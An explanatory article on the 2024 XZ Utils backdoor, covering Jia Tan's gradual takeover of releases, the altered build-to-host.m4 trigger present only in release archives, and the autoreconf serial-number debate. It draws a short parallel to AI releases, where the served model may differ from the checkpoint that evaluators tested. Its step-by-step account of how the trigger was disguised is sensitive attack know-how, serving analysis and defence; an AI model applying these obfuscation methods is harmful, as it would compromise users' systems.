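# The XZ Utils backdoor: a trigger in the release archives that was absent from the public repository, and its parallel in AI model release

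## From source code to installed program, and from checkpoint to served model

The XZ Utils backdoor was malicious code in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. The two versions came out in February and March 2024, and on 29 March Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor on a public security mailing list. Most of the malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as test files, and did nothing on its own. The instruction that unpacked it and built it into the program was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source code that Linux distributions download and compile. Someone who read the whole repository would not have found that instruction, but a distribution that built from the archive could end up with a login server open to the attacker. Similarly, the AI model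 that answers users' requests may not be the one that evaluators tested before release.

### The library and its repository

XZ Utils compresses and decompresses files, much like the older tool gzip. Lasse Collin has maintained it since about 2009 under the name Tukaani Project. Its core is liblzma, which Tukaani's *liblzma (XZ Utils) 5.8.2* describes as a general-purpose compression library, meaning code that other programs load instead of including their own compression code.

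A program can load liblzma even if its developers never chose to use it. OpenSSH, the usual server program for remote logins, does not use liblzma directly. But Debian and several other distributions patch OpenSSH to report its status to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on Linux, and the library they use for this depends on liblzma. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) described this chain, through which code from a compression library ran inside the program that decides who may log in.

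A project's public repository contains its source files and a record of every change to them. XZ Utils uses the version-control tool Git for its repository. Each recorded change is called a commit and has an author, a message and an identifier that Git computes from the files and the earlier history. A tag is a readable name, such as v5.6.1, that points to one commit and so identifies the state of the files for that version.

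A commit identifier always refers to the same contents, but a maintainer can delete a tag and recreate it on a different commit. This happened, harmlessly, with version 5.4.4. According to the review notes Collin published at Tukaani after the attack, Jia Tan, the co-maintainer who later made the two malicious releases, had tagged a commit that was not on any public branch (line of development). The tag was then removed and recreated on a commit with the same contents. The change log inside the archive still lists two commits under identifiers that do not match the tag.

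A release archive, or tarball, is the file of source code that a project publishes for each version so that others can download and build it. Distributions have mostly built their packages from this archive, while people who review a project's code mostly read its commits.

### The path of an ordinary release

XZ Utils builds with Autotools (Autoconf, Automake and Libtool), which turn short templates into long build scripts. The maintainer writes a template called configure.ac, which lists what the build must find out about a machine, such as its compiler and the functions its system offers. For common checks, the template calls ready-made macros stored in m4 files. Another template, Makefile.am, lists the parts of the program and how they fit together. Both templates are in the repository, so anyone who follows the project can see every change to them as a commit. People review this part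 of a release closely, at least when somebody has the time. In his Tukaani notes, Collin goes through Jia Tan's commits in order and objects even to misplaced quotation marks in the messages of configure.ac.

Next, the person making the release runs a script called autogen.sh, or the command autoreconf, on their own computer. This copies more m4 files into the source directory from packages installed on that computer, then expands the templates. Autoconf produces a shell script called configure. Automake reads each Makefile.am and generates a Makefile.in, as the Automake manual explains (GNU, 2021). Git leaves the copied m4 files out of the repository because they are on the project's ignore list, which Collin considers correct practice. The programmer Russ Cox (2024) notes in *The xz attack shell script* that configure and its support files usually go only into the archive. Normally, only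 the person making the release sees this exact set of files before publication. Even that person has little reason to read them, since they are either generated by a tool or macros from another project. The attacker altered one of these m4 files.

The command "make dist" then packs the release files into an archive. According to GNU's *Basics of Distribution*, Automake selects most of these files automatically. It includes the files that the templates pull in and the helper scripts it has added, and the maintainer lists any others by hand. XZ Utils has its own command, "make mydist", which runs "make dist" and also removes the maintainer's user and group numbers from the archive and makes file permissions uniform.

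A second person sometimes checked the release archives. Before version 5.4.5 became official, Collin noticed that its archives had the wrong permissions and user IDs, probably because Jia Tan had run the plain "make dist". Collin compared the archive with one he had made himself, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. Such a comparison could have exposed an altered m4 file, but this one was prompted by the wrong permissions.

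The maintainer signs the finished archive and uploads it with the signature. Distributions such as Debian and Fedora then package the software for their users, and they call the project that writes it upstream. The packager, who is responsible for one program within a distribution, downloads the archive, typically checks its signature against a stored public key, and adds the distribution's own patches and build instructions. Björn Persson pointed out on a Fedora mailing list that Fedora's package for XZ Utils had contained Jia Tan's public key since 4 May 2023, when it moved to version 5.4.3. Packagers usually look at the release notes and check that the package builds and passes its tests. Hardly anyone reads a generated configure script, which runs to many thousands of lines.

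On the build machine, the configure script runs first, probing the system and writing the final Makefiles. The program "make" follows these to compile each source file into object code and link the pieces into liblzma. Automake adds rules that regenerate configure whenever configure.ac is newer, but they have no effect on a freshly unpacked archive. *Version Control*, a chapter of GNU's Automake manual, explains that the archive preserves the files' timestamps, by which the generated files are up to date. The machine therefore runs the script that the maintainer shipped, unless the packager deliberately regenerates it. People tend to open a build log only when the build fails. Users install the compiled library, usually in a routine update, without seeing any source code.

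### Why archives hold files that the repository lacks

The extra files usefully let people compile XZ Utils from the archive with a compiler and a shell, without needing Autoconf or Automake, let alone the particular versions that the maintainer had. GNU's *Making Releases*, part of the GNU coding standards, distinguishes source files, which humans write, from non-source files, which programs produce from them. It allows non-source files in an archive if they are up to date and do not depend on the type of machine.

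Simon Josefsson, a Debian packager, adds in *Towards reproducible minimal source code tarballs?* that ready-made files are important for getting software running on unusual systems that don't have the tools yet. But he thinks shipping them has become a burden, since most modern distributions have the tools and would rather rebuild everything from source.

Release archives include ready-made translations and documentation for similar reasons. The XZ Utils repository contains the translators' text files, and "make mydist" updates them and compiles them into binary form so that people building the package do not need the translation compiler. The project's archives have also contained a generated change log, PDF versions of the manuals and, for a time, web pages describing the library's programming interface.

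The project could have put all these generated files in the repository too, as some projects do. The Automake manual describes maintainers as divided over this. Keeping generated files under version control causes timestamp problems, because a fresh checkout can make an outdated file look new. It also fills the history with meaningless changes whenever two developers have different versions of the tools. Leaving the files out avoids these problems, but the manual points out that each developer then works with their own generated files, so only the person who makes the archive tests the ones that go into it. If that person's tools produce faulty output, the other developers have no chance to notice.

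The manual addresses accidents, but the same blind spot helps someone who changes a generated file on purpose. That person also benefits from the fact that nearly every Autotools archive of this kind differs from its repository, so a difference alone arouses no suspicion.

### What a hash and a signature prove

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and if the method is sound, two files with the same hash are identical. *Should we stop distributing source tarballs?*, by the KDE developer Vuorela (2024), counts this among the advantages of archives, because distributions can compare hashes to check that they all started from the same file. For XZ Utils 5.6.1, the hashes would have matched because every distribution had the same malicious archive. A matching hash is no evidence of what the file contains or where it came from. Nor does a mismatch show that the source code differs,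 since two archives of identical files can have different hashes if they were packed with different options.

Git's commit identifiers are also hashes, traditionally made with an older algorithm called SHA-1. Josefsson objects to relying on them because SHA-1 is broken, meaning that someone can construct two different files with the same hash. This is a fair objection to replacing signed archives with bare commit identifiers, but the XZ attack did not depend on this weakness, because the attacker never needed to forge a commit identifier.

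A maintainer signs a file with a secret private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. This protects users if a stranger breaks into the download server and swaps the archive, but not if the key's holder is malicious. Collin, writing as Larhzu, states in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan created and signed the archives of both malicious versions, so the signatures were genuine.

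A valid signature cannot establish that the key's usual holder made it. Soon after the disclosure, Persson considered two explanations, both compatible with the signatures: an attacker who had prepared for a long time, or an honest developer who had lost control of the signing key and several accounts.

Maintainers can also sign tags, separately from archives. For versions 5.2.11 and 5.4.2, Jia Tan signed the tags, while Collin made and signed the archives. Neither kind of signature shows whether the files in the archive match the files under the tag.

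### Two kinds of archive on a GitHub release page

XZ Utils published the two malicious releases on GitHub, a website that hosts Git repositories. A GitHub release page can offer two kinds of archive. GitHub generates the ones marked "Source code (zip)" and "Source code (tar.gz)" from the tagged commit with the command "git archive", as GitHub's *Downloading source code archives* explains. These are snapshots of the repository, so for a project like XZ Utils they contain no configure script. The maintainer uploads the other files, called release assets, which can contain anything. The archive that "make dist" produces is an asset, and a packager who wants something that builds straight away will take that one. Freund found the trigger in the uploaded archives of 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 but not in the generated ones.

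GitHub creates its own archives on request, keeps them temporarily, and recreates them when needed. The files inside stay the same as long as the tag does, but the archive's bytes may change. On 30 January 2023, GitHub installed a new version of Git that compressed archives slightly differently. The files inside were identical, but the archives' hashes changed, so systems that had recorded the old hashes refused the downloads. GitHub's *Git archive checksums may change* (2023) announced that the company was reversing the change. Its *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes* then promised stable bytes for at least a year and advised people who need stable archives for security to use uploaded assets instead. This advice helps users who worry about a file changing after they have checked it, but it also directs the most careful users to archives that nobody has shown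 to match the repository.

A maintainer could also replace an uploaded asset, as Jia Tan did with a 5.4.4 archive after Collin remarked that it was too large. In June 2025, GitHub introduced automatic SHA-256 hashes for every uploaded file (*Releases now expose digests for release assets*, 2025). In October, it added an option to lock a release on publication (*Immutable releases are now generally available*, 2025). Under that option, nobody can alter the assets or move the tag, and GitHub issues a signed record of the tag, the commit and the assets, according to its *Immutable releases*. These measures guard against changes after publication, but the XZ archives were malicious from the day they appeared. An immutable release would have locked them in place next to a commit that they did not match.

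### Weights, checkpoints and served models

An AI model also passes through several forms before it reaches users. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, and the evaluated checkpoint is the one that internal or outside evaluators tested before release. The served model, which answers users' requests, consists of the weights as converted for use, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with each request), the filters, the routing that decides which model handles a request, and other settings. A developer can change any of these after the evaluation, so evaluators who examined the checkpoint are in much the same position as people who read the XZ repository but never opened the release archive.

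## How the attacker came to control the releases

Lasse Collin was the only maintainer of XZ Utils in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan submitted a first patch. Eighteen months later, Jia Tan was making the release archives. Collin agreed to this handover under pressure, and it was gradual enough to show which powers the attack depended on.

### First patches and complaints from strangers

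Jia Tan's GitHub account dates from 26 January 2021, according to *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky. The first patch to XZ Utils, on 29 October, only added a settings file for text editors. A second, a month later, fixed an apparent obstacle to reproducible builds, which produce bit-for-bit identical results from the same inputs and tools. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Cox found that these patches and later ones seem fine even in retrospect. Collin merged the first commit under Jia Tan's email address on 7 February 2022.

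Jia Tan also worked on other projects. In November 2021, Jia Tan replaced a safe printing function in libarchive, a library for reading archive files, with a less secure one, and the project accepted the change. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, call this the first suspicious commit but could not tell whether it was related to the XZ backdoor.

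In April 2022, Jia Tan posted a patch for converting compression settings to and from text. Someone called Jigar Kumar then began complaining on the project's mailing list that the patch was taking too long. Kumar sent six such messages in two threads between 27 April and 22 June, according to email headers reproduced by Securelist (Cox dates the first a few days earlier). Collin had merged four of Jia Tan's patches by then, so the complaint that nothing was ever merged was exaggerated.

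On 19 May, a second stranger, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised the same day and wrote that his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan, who had been helping him off the mailing list, might have a bigger role in future. On 7 June, Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. Two weeks later, Ens expressed sympathy, then used the illness as an argument for handing over part of the work. The next day, Kumar asked Jia Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" By 29 June, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer already.

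Collin had raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, almost three weeks before Kumar demanded a new maintainer, so the harshest emails can't have given him the idea, though they may well have hurried him. Sam James, a developer of the distribution Gentoo who had known the XZ project for years, wrote in 2024 that Collin consented to Jia Tan becoming release manager but had felt pressured into it. Allbery (2024), in *Validating tarballs against git repositories*, a thread among Debian developers, called it a sad irony that Collin had done what people advise overloaded maintainers to do, which is to find a co-maintainer and not hold up work they have no time to check in detail.

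Kumar and Ens were probably not real people. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Kumar and Ens also never returned to the XZ list. Securelist adds that the messages from Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan contain similar spelling and grammar mistakes. This evidence is circumstantial, and nobody has shown who wrote the emails.

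### From committing code to running the releases

Jia Tan began to speak for the project before having any special access to it, posting the plan for version 5.4.0 to the mailing list on 27 September 2022. Collin added Jia Tan to the project's GitHub organisation on 28 October, and a month later he replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that reached both of them. Jia Tan's signing key has a creation date of 28 December. The earliest firm evidence of commit access is from 30 December, when Jia Tan merged a batch of commits directly into the repository.

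Jia Tan took longer to gain control of the releases. Collin tagged and built 5.4.1 on 11 January 2023. Cox calls this Collin's final release and says Jia Tan both tagged and built 5.4.2 on 18 March. Collin says he built the 5.4.2 archive himself and Jia Tan only created the tag. Collin's account is more reliable because he knows what he did, and it fits his general statement, posted as Larhzu, that he created every archive that bears his signature. Jia Tan's first archive in the 5.4 series was therefore 5.4.3, which Fedora packaged on 4 May 2023.

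The distributions then had to accept a new signing key, and they did so at once. Fedora added the key with 5.4.3, and Gentoo added it a day later (James, 2023, *sec-keys/openpgp-keys-jiatan*). A year later, someone asked James what chain of trust had justified adding the key. He answered that checking the chain of trust would not have helped, because Jia Tan really was the release manager and Collin had signed the key.

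Meanwhile Jia Tan gained influence over one of the project's automated tests. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, feeds programs malformed input to find bugs and reports them to a contact in each project. In March 2023, Jia Tan asked Google to replace Collin's address with Jia Tan's, and Collin approved the change. In June, a newcomer called Hans Jansen contributed code that lets liblzma choose the fastest version of a function when it starts. The backdoor later used this mechanism, known as ifunc, to get itself called. In July, Jia Tan asked for ifunc to be switched off in the OSS-Fuzz builds, saying that it clashed with another testing tool. According to Lins and colleagues, a bot labelled the request ready to merge after checking that it came from a listed contact with a history of contributions, and it was quickly approved. Cox thinks the request may have been innocent, because ifunc did cause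 trouble for such tools.

On 19 January 2024, Jia Tan moved the project's website to GitHub's hosting service, at xz.tukaani.org. Collin presumably set up that address, since he controlled the tukaani.org domain. The move let Jia Tan change the page where people looked for downloads, though Collin said after the attack that Jia Tan never had access to the main tukaani.org site.

Fedora changed its download source at about the same time. On 29 March, Mikel Olasagasti pointed out on a Fedora mailing list that the package had switched from tukaani.org to GitHub releases two months earlier, and asked why. He also quoted the XZ website's advice to ignore the archives that GitHub generates automatically. This was ordinary advice for an Autotools project, but it also steered people away from the archives that lacked the trigger. The switch probably mattered less than it seemed to that day. As Persson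 noted in reply, older archives on tukaani.org already bore Jia Tan's signature. Since only Collin could upload files there, he was presumably publishing archives that Jia Tan had made, and downloading from GitHub meant that he no longer had to upload them.

The dates below mark the earliest known use of each power, so Jia Tan may have held some powers a little sooner.

| Power | Who held it in 2021 | Jia Tan's first known use | What Collin kept |
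|---|---|---|---|
| Committing code | Collin | 30 December 2022 | Commit access throughout |
| Tagging a version | Collin | 18 March 2023 (5.4.2) | The ability to tag, through his own access |
| Building the archive | Collin | By 4 May 2023 (5.4.3) | The ability to build one, as he did to check 5.4.5 |
| Signing the archive | Collin | By 4 May 2023 (5.4.3) | His own key |
| Hosting | Collin, at tukaani.org | By August 2023 for downloads on GitHub (5.4.4); 19 January 2024 for the website | Sole control of the main tukaani.org site |
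| Persuading distributions | Anyone could ask; packagers decided | 27 February 2024 (Fedora) | His standing as the original maintainer |

### Why commit access was not enough

Between December 2022 and the spring of 2023, Jia Tan could commit code, but Collin still made the release archives. The attack could not have worked then in the form it eventually took. Jia Tan could have committed the test files that held the payload, but the trigger was in an altered m4 file on Jia Tan's computer. When Collin prepared a release, the build tools would have copied the m4 files from his own computer, so the archive would have contained the payload without the trigger needed to activate it.

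Making the release archive let Jia Tan add the trigger after the last point at which anyone else would normally look. If Jia Tan had committed it to the repository instead, it would have been a visible change to the build system, and Collin read other people's build changes and often corrected them.

The power to make archives would technically have been enough without commit access, because the person who packs an archive can put anything in it, including the payload. But that archive would have contained test files that were missing from the repository. Unlike m4 files, which people expect to be missing, test files are normally in both places, so even a casual comparison could have raised questions. Because the payload was already committed, the altered m4 file was the only difference that could reveal the attack.

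The attacker needed to sign 5.6.0 with a key that packagers already trusted. By February 2024, Jia Tan had signed the archives of 5.2.12 and of 5.4.3 to 5.4.6. Collin later checked them all and found no malicious content. Distributions therefore had months of experience with the key when Jia Tan used it to sign 5.6.0.

### Getting 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 into distributions

Jia Tan committed the payload on 23 February 2024 and released 5.6.0 the next day. Debian's changelog for the package (2025) shows that Sebastian Andrzej Siewior, who had packaged most recent versions, uploaded 5.6.0 to Debian's development branch on 26 February. There is no sign that he needed persuading. Speed also made the release attractive. Nader (2024), in *Please sync xz-utils 5.6.0-0.2 from Debian experimental*, asked Ubuntu to adopt it after measuring 60% faster decompression on ordinary PC processors. Nothing links him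 to the attacker.

On 27 February, Jia Tan began emailing Richard Jones, a Red Hat developer, directly to get the new version into Fedora 40, as Jones privately confirmed to Cox. After the disclosure, Jones (2024) checked Fedora's finished packages and found the payload in them. He thought Fedora 40 had been lucky, because a freeze on changes before its beta release had limited the exposure, but that Fedora 41 had not been as lucky.

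Jia Tan then had reason to hurry. On 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma at startup, and systemd merged the change on 5 March. Once distributions adopted it, the backdoor would no longer have been able to reach the login server. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attacker knew this change was coming and sped up, but no direct evidence supports that. The backdoor was also causing memory errors on Fedora and related systems. Jia Tan released version 5.6.1 on 9 March with altered backdoor files that stopped the errors.

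On 25 March, Hans Jansen, who had not been active in the project since contributing the ifunc code, filed a request for Debian to adopt 5.6.1. Two unknown accounts, krygorin4545 and misoeater91, wrote in support the next day. Thorsten Glaser, a Debian developer, objected to someone other than the package's maintainer uploading a whole new version, and asked whether the maintainer was still active. Krygorin4545 dismissed this as a policy debate and said that the named maintainer had uploaded nothing for five years. This was accurate. Debian's changelog lists that maintainer's last upload in January 2019, so the Debian package had been relying on volunteers stepping in, much as XZ Utils had. Siewior uploaded 5.6.1 on the evening of 27 March, closed Jansen's request and took over the package. He might have uploaded it without the campaign, since he had regularly packaged earlier versions.

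Ubuntu takes many packages from Debian, so Jia Tan next asked Ubuntu to adopt Debian's package of 5.6.1. In the request, *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, Jia Tan wrote as "one of the upstream maintainers" and described 5.6.1 as a bug-fix release that would stop false warnings from Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors. Jia Tan did not mention that the backdoor had caused some of those warnings. The request was sent at 12:45 UTC on 28 March, according to the bug tracker's email. A little over two hours later, Debian's security team prepared an urgent return to 5.4.5 because Freund had privately reported the backdoor. Ubuntu never carried out the request.

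Collin seems to have suspected nothing. On 20 March he sent the Linux kernel developers a set of patches for the kernel's copy of the XZ code. In the first, *[PATCH 01/11] MAINTAINERS*, he named Jia Tan as the project's other maintainer. Cox sees no sign of bad faith in this.

### What is known about who Jia Tan was

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. Jones (2024) wrote on the day of the disclosure that "Jia Tan" and "Hans Jansen" were almost certainly not real people's names. The current XZ Utils AUTHORS file lists Jia Tan as co-maintainer from 2022 to 2024 and attributes the backdoor to "He and the team behind him", without naming anyone on that team.

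Early attempts to locate Jia Tan relied heavily on time zones, because each Git commit records the time-zone setting of the computer that made it. Jia Tan's commits mostly had the setting for UTC+8, which covers China and Singapore among other places, but a few had UTC+2, which in winter matches Finland and much of eastern Europe. Many people took those few as a slip that revealed the attacker's true location. The developer Alejandro Colomar withdrew that reading in an exchange with Bachmeyer, *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024). Jia Tan had reapplied some of Collin's commits with a Git option that copies the original author's date, which also copied Collin's Finnish time zone. With those commits explained, Colomar found Jia Tan's activity to be consistently UTC+8. This is still weak evidence of where Jia Tan was, because anyone can set a computer to any time zone.

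Someone who may have been Jia Tan joined the XZ chat channel on 29 March 2024 from an internet address in Singapore. Securelist traced the address to a commercial VPN, a service that hides where its users are, so it is weak evidence of where that person was.

The number of people involved is also unclear. Jia Tan made the malicious commits at times of day that do not fit the earlier pattern of work. Securelist suggests that a second person may have used the account, that Jia Tan may have been in a rush, or that a team may have divided up the work. It also raises the possibility that Jia Tan was an honest contributor whom others manipulated in early 2024, and that Kumar and Ens were unconnected people who happened to complain. Securelist calls all of this speculation. In *Half a Second*, a book about the case last updated in July 2026, Mastronardi (2026) wrote that the operator had never been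 identified and might never be.

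## The trigger in the release archive

The file m4/build-to-host.m4 started the backdoor. Jia Tan took a genuine macro file of that name, added 27 lines to it and packed it into the archives of 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Near the end of the configure script's run, the added lines found a test file in the source tree, repaired it, decompressed it and ran the shell script inside.

### Where the genuine file comes from

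The genuine build-to-host.m4 belongs to gnulib, a GNU collection of code and macros that other projects copy into their own. Its main macro, gl_BUILD_TO_HOST, translates directory names for programs built on one type of system to run on another, since the two may write those names differently. It also adds the backslashes and quotation marks the names need.

Bachmeyer (2024), in *GNU Coding Standards, automake, and the recent xz-utils backdoor*, found that no committed version of XZ Utils' configure.ac had ever used this macro directly. It comes in through gettext, the GNU toolkit for translating a program's messages. The configure.ac file calls gettext's main macro, defined in gettext.m4, and since a change on 18 February 2023 that macro has called gl_BUILD_TO_HOST. Anyone preparing an XZ Utils release with a recent gettext therefore gets build-to-host.m4 too.

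build-to-host is a real gnulib file with a good reason to be in the release archive, as a packager who looked it up would have found, but the content of the archive's copy was wrong. Freund wrote in his disclosure that the XZ code in Git does not use build-to-host. This is true of the project's own templates, but it could suggest that the file did not belong in the archive.

Bachmeyer considers the gettext change innocent, and it came about a year before Jia Tan exploited it. The attacker had certainly studied it, because one of the scripts hidden in the test files searches gettext.m4 for a comment that the change deleted. Bachmeyer had a feeling that the attacker had been waiting for an excuse to alter macro files and found one when updating them for 5.6.0. That is a guess, and the attacker could equally have picked a suitable file from the m4 files already on hand.

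### What the added lines did

The added lines are easiest to follow in the order they ran, which differs from their order in the file. The genuine file has an initialisation macro near the end that runs before the main macro above it, and the attacker added code to both. Anyone reading from the top sees certain variables used before the lines that set them, so Cox's walkthrough in *The xz attack shell script* starts near the bottom.

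The code first searched every file in the source tree for a line ending in four hash signs, five letters or digits, and four more hash signs. When Cox ran an equivalent search, it matched only one file, tests/files/bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz, which contains the text "####Hello####". Because the code searched by content, the macro file did not have to mention that file or the test directory. The comment above the search was about finding macros that Automake defines, "in the order listed" in Automake's documentation. The code stored the result in a variable called gl_am_configmake, whose name starts with gnulib's usual "gl_" prefix and "am", a common abbreviation for Automake.

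The code then set another variable, HAVE_PKG_CONFIGMAKE, to 1 if the search had succeeded and to 0 if not. Configure scripts contain many such variables, but this one seems to have had no function. Someone who replied to Freund's post within a day found nothing else that used it.

The test file was a damaged XZ file, as its name suggested. The attacker had damaged it by swapping tabs with spaces and hyphens with underscores, and the macro file held the command to swap them back. The command used tr, a standard Unix tool for replacing characters. The attacker stored this command in a variable called gl_path_map, directly below two genuine variables that deal with backslashes and quotation marks. A "path map" that swaps a few characters looks normal in a macro that converts directory paths.

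The code then had to decompress the repaired file with the xz program, but the added lines do not contain the letters "xz". The code took the name of the file it had found and removed everything up to the last dot. This left "xz", which is both the file's extension and the program's name. The attacker called the variable a prefix, although it held a suffix. This method required xz on the build machine, and Cox thinks almost any build machine would have it.

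The main macro joined these parts into one command to read the test file, swap the characters, decompress the result and discard any error messages. The command used sed, a text-editing tool, to read the file. Its instruction to sed, "r\n", looks like it concerns line endings, but it tells sed to insert the contents of a file called "\n". Since no such file exists, sed prints the test file unchanged. At this point the command was only text in a variable, and nothing had run it.

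Autoconf lets any macro register a command to run at the end of configure, when a helper script called config.status writes the final Makefiles. The attacker registered one under the name "build-to-host" that ran the stored text as a command and executed the output in a shell. A four-line comment described this as a way to avoid duplicating "host conversion code" in config.status. Five more lines declared variables in the style of Libtool's macros, one of them for a genuine gnulib variable. These declarations let the script from the test file later read the character swap from config.status. That script then unpacked the rest of the payload and altered the Makefile for liblzma.

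The attacker kept all of the genuine code, so the directory names were still correct. If the search found no matching file, the stored command was empty and configure finished as usual, without breaking the build or printing an error.

### How the file looked to a reader

Six of the 27 added lines were comments and two were blank. Cox writes that the changes would have looked "fairly plausible" to anyone who thought to check. Guillem Jover, a Debian developer who considers himself fluent in m4, wrote in *Validating tarballs against git repositories* that he would not have found the file suspicious if he had skimmed it. Adrian Bunk attached the altered file to an email in *New supply-chain security tool* and challenged readers to find the malicious part without looking at an explanation.

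All three already knew about the attack, and nobody has tested how many unprepared reviewers would have caught it. A slow reader could have found reason for suspicion, because a macro for translating directory names doesn't need to search the whole source tree for hash signs or send anything to a shell. But the reader had to connect lines from different parts of the file to see that the macro was doing these things.

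The attacker also changed the header. Cox counts the copyright years among the disguises because the standard file he used for comparison had 2023 and the altered one had 2023–2024. But the person who replied to Freund compared the altered file with another gnulib copy that already had 2023–2024, so the attacker may have started from that version. The change to the header's serial number had less to do with disguise than with what happens when a distribution rebuilds the configure script.

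### The entry in .gitignore

On 15 February 2024, eight days before committing the payload, Jia Tan added build-to-host.m4 to m4/.gitignore. Git leaves out the names in this file when it lists new files that a developer has not yet committed.

In his review notes at Tukaani, Collin calls the .gitignore entry correct because the project also ignores the other m4 files that autogen.sh copies in. An honest maintainer who had moved to a newer gettext would have made the same change, so a reviewer would have had no reason to object to the commit.

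The entry was still useful to the attacker because it kept the file out of Git's list and prevented anyone from committing it by accident. Without the entry, any other developer who ran autogen.sh with a recent gettext would have seen an unfamiliar file in that list, and might have asked about it or committed it. That developer would have had the genuine version. Committing it would have created a problem for Jia Tan, because the file in the release archive would then have differed from the file of the same name in Git.

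Jover also saw a danger that a checking tool might skip the files named in a project's .gitignore, which would let the attacker choose what gets checked.

### The serial number and autoreconf

Many m4 files have a serial number near the top, which their developers raise with each change. The genuine build-to-host.m4 had serial number 3, and the attacker changed it to 30. The altered file stayed in place when Debian refreshed the build system. The higher number was probably not the reason, although several people who analysed the attack concluded that it was.

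When Debian builds a typical Autotools package, a helper runs "autoreconf -f -i", which replaces the archive's configure script with a new one made from the templates and m4 files. Bunk points out that Debian did this for the backdoored XZ packages too. If the attacker had put the trigger only in the configure script, this step would have removed it. But the trigger was also in an m4 file, so the new script contained it too.

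To get rid of it, autoreconf would have had to replace the m4 files as well. Jover had expected it to, since the option "-f" is short for "--force", but it left both gettext.m4 and build-to-host.m4 alone. This mattered because Jia Tan had prepared the archive with gettext 0.22.4, while Debian had 0.21, which predates the change that introduced gl_BUILD_TO_HOST. If Debian's tools had put back their own gettext.m4, nothing would have called the altered macro. The table follows Jover's reasoning and shows how the result depends on the gettext version and on whether autoreconf replaces the m4 files.

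| Debian's gettext | Refreshing replaces the archive's m4 files | What happens to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | No (the actual case) | It runs, because the archive's gettext.m4 calls the altered macro |
| 0.21 | Yes | It stays in the source directory, but nothing calls it |
| 0.22 or later | No | It runs |
| 0.22 or later | Yes | The genuine build-to-host.m4 overwrites it |

Jover warned that in the second case the altered file could become active again when Debian moved to a newer gettext, unless the tools also replaced build-to-host.m4 then. Cleaning the source once, when a packager first imports it, would therefore be less safe than cleaning it at every build. He also expected that an attacker blocked from this route would have found another way into the build system.

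On 31 March, Jover (2024), in *autoreconf --force seemingly does not forcibly update everything*, asked the Autoconf developers to make "--force" replace files even when the replacement was older, or to add an option that would. Bruno Haible, who works on both gettext and gnulib, replied in the same thread the next day that the behaviour was "very much intended", because serial numbers exist to stop tools from overwriting a newer m4 file with an older one (Haible, 2024). Debian's stable version still had gettext 0.21, with serial 71 of gettext.m4, while gettext 0.22 had serial 77. If the older copy took precedence, users of a Debian release might wait four or five years for new gettext features, and users of Red Hat's releases ten years or more.

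Haible added that if the tools preferred the lower number, the attacker would have chosen serial 1 instead of 30. That is a good argument against reversing the rule, but Jover wanted an option that ignored the numbers altogether, so no number would have helped the attacker. Haible's point about old distributions is a better objection, because Jover's option would sometimes remove working features. Jover (2024) recognised the risk and told other Debian developers that they might have to rebuild all their packages to find out what a real "--force" would break. A reply in *autoreconf --force not forcing* (2024) raised the question of whether gnulib supports moving its m4 files to another version on their own.

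Both sides had assumed that the serial number worked. On 4 April, James (2024), in *serial number format*, asked the gnulib developers about a mismatch he had noticed while building a tool to check m4 files against known versions. Automake's documentation describes a line that starts with a hash sign, followed by "serial" and the number, but many gnulib files, including build-to-host.m4, had the file's own name before "serial".

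Haible checked the code of aclocal, the part of Automake that collects the m4 files a project needs, and replied that the serial number line in the genuine build-to-host.m4 "has no effect". Aclocal recognises a serial number only when nothing but spaces separates the hash sign from the word "serial". Haible had not read the documentation and thought he could put the file's name on the same line. The attacker kept the line's format and changed only the number, from 3 to 30, so aclocal would have ignored the new number too.

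The altered file survived simply because, when serial numbers don't determine which copy to use, aclocal takes the first one it finds, and it searches the package's own m4 directory before the system's. The file would have stayed in place with serial 3 or with no serial at all. Running aclocal with "--force" would not have replaced it either, since that option has no effect on local macro files, according to documentation Haible had quoted earlier the same day. Anyone who wants the system's versions has to delete the local ones and run "aclocal --install".

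Jones (2024) had found the same remedy for Fedora, where autoreconf brought in a clean build-to-host.m4 only after someone had deleted the altered one. On Debian, a packager would also have had to delete gettext.m4, because gettext 0.21 had no genuine build-to-host.m4 to replace the altered one. Deleting every m4 file is not safe in general, because some projects keep their own m4 files in the same directory. Jover gave dpkg, Debian's package tool, as an example.

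The attacker probably believed that the serial number mattered. Hank Leininger had written that serial numbers turned out not to matter but that this attacker seemed to think they did. McVittie (2024) replied in *Update on the distro-backdoor-scanner effort* that a high number should keep a backdoor in place when a distribution runs autoreconf. This is a convincing account of the attacker's purpose, and it explains a jump from 3 to 30 better than any ordinary revision would, although the high number could not have had that effect in the format the attacker used.

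Haible corrected the header format throughout gnulib on 4 April. When one copy of a file has a valid serial number and the other has none, "aclocal --install" uses the copy with the number, so it would now use a corrected system copy instead of the altered file in the XZ archives. But an attacker who has read the discussion can write "serial 30" on a line of its own, and aclocal will then use the altered file because of its higher number, as Jover feared.

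The Autotools programs still seem to treat "--force" as they did in 2024. Autoconf 2.73, released in March 2026, made autoreconf overwrite fewer files. According to the release notes reproduced by Dubbs in *autoconf-2.73*, autoreconf now replaces a project's configuration header template that appears to be hand-written only if the user gives a new, separate option. The notes list no change to the handling of m4 files or their serial numbers.

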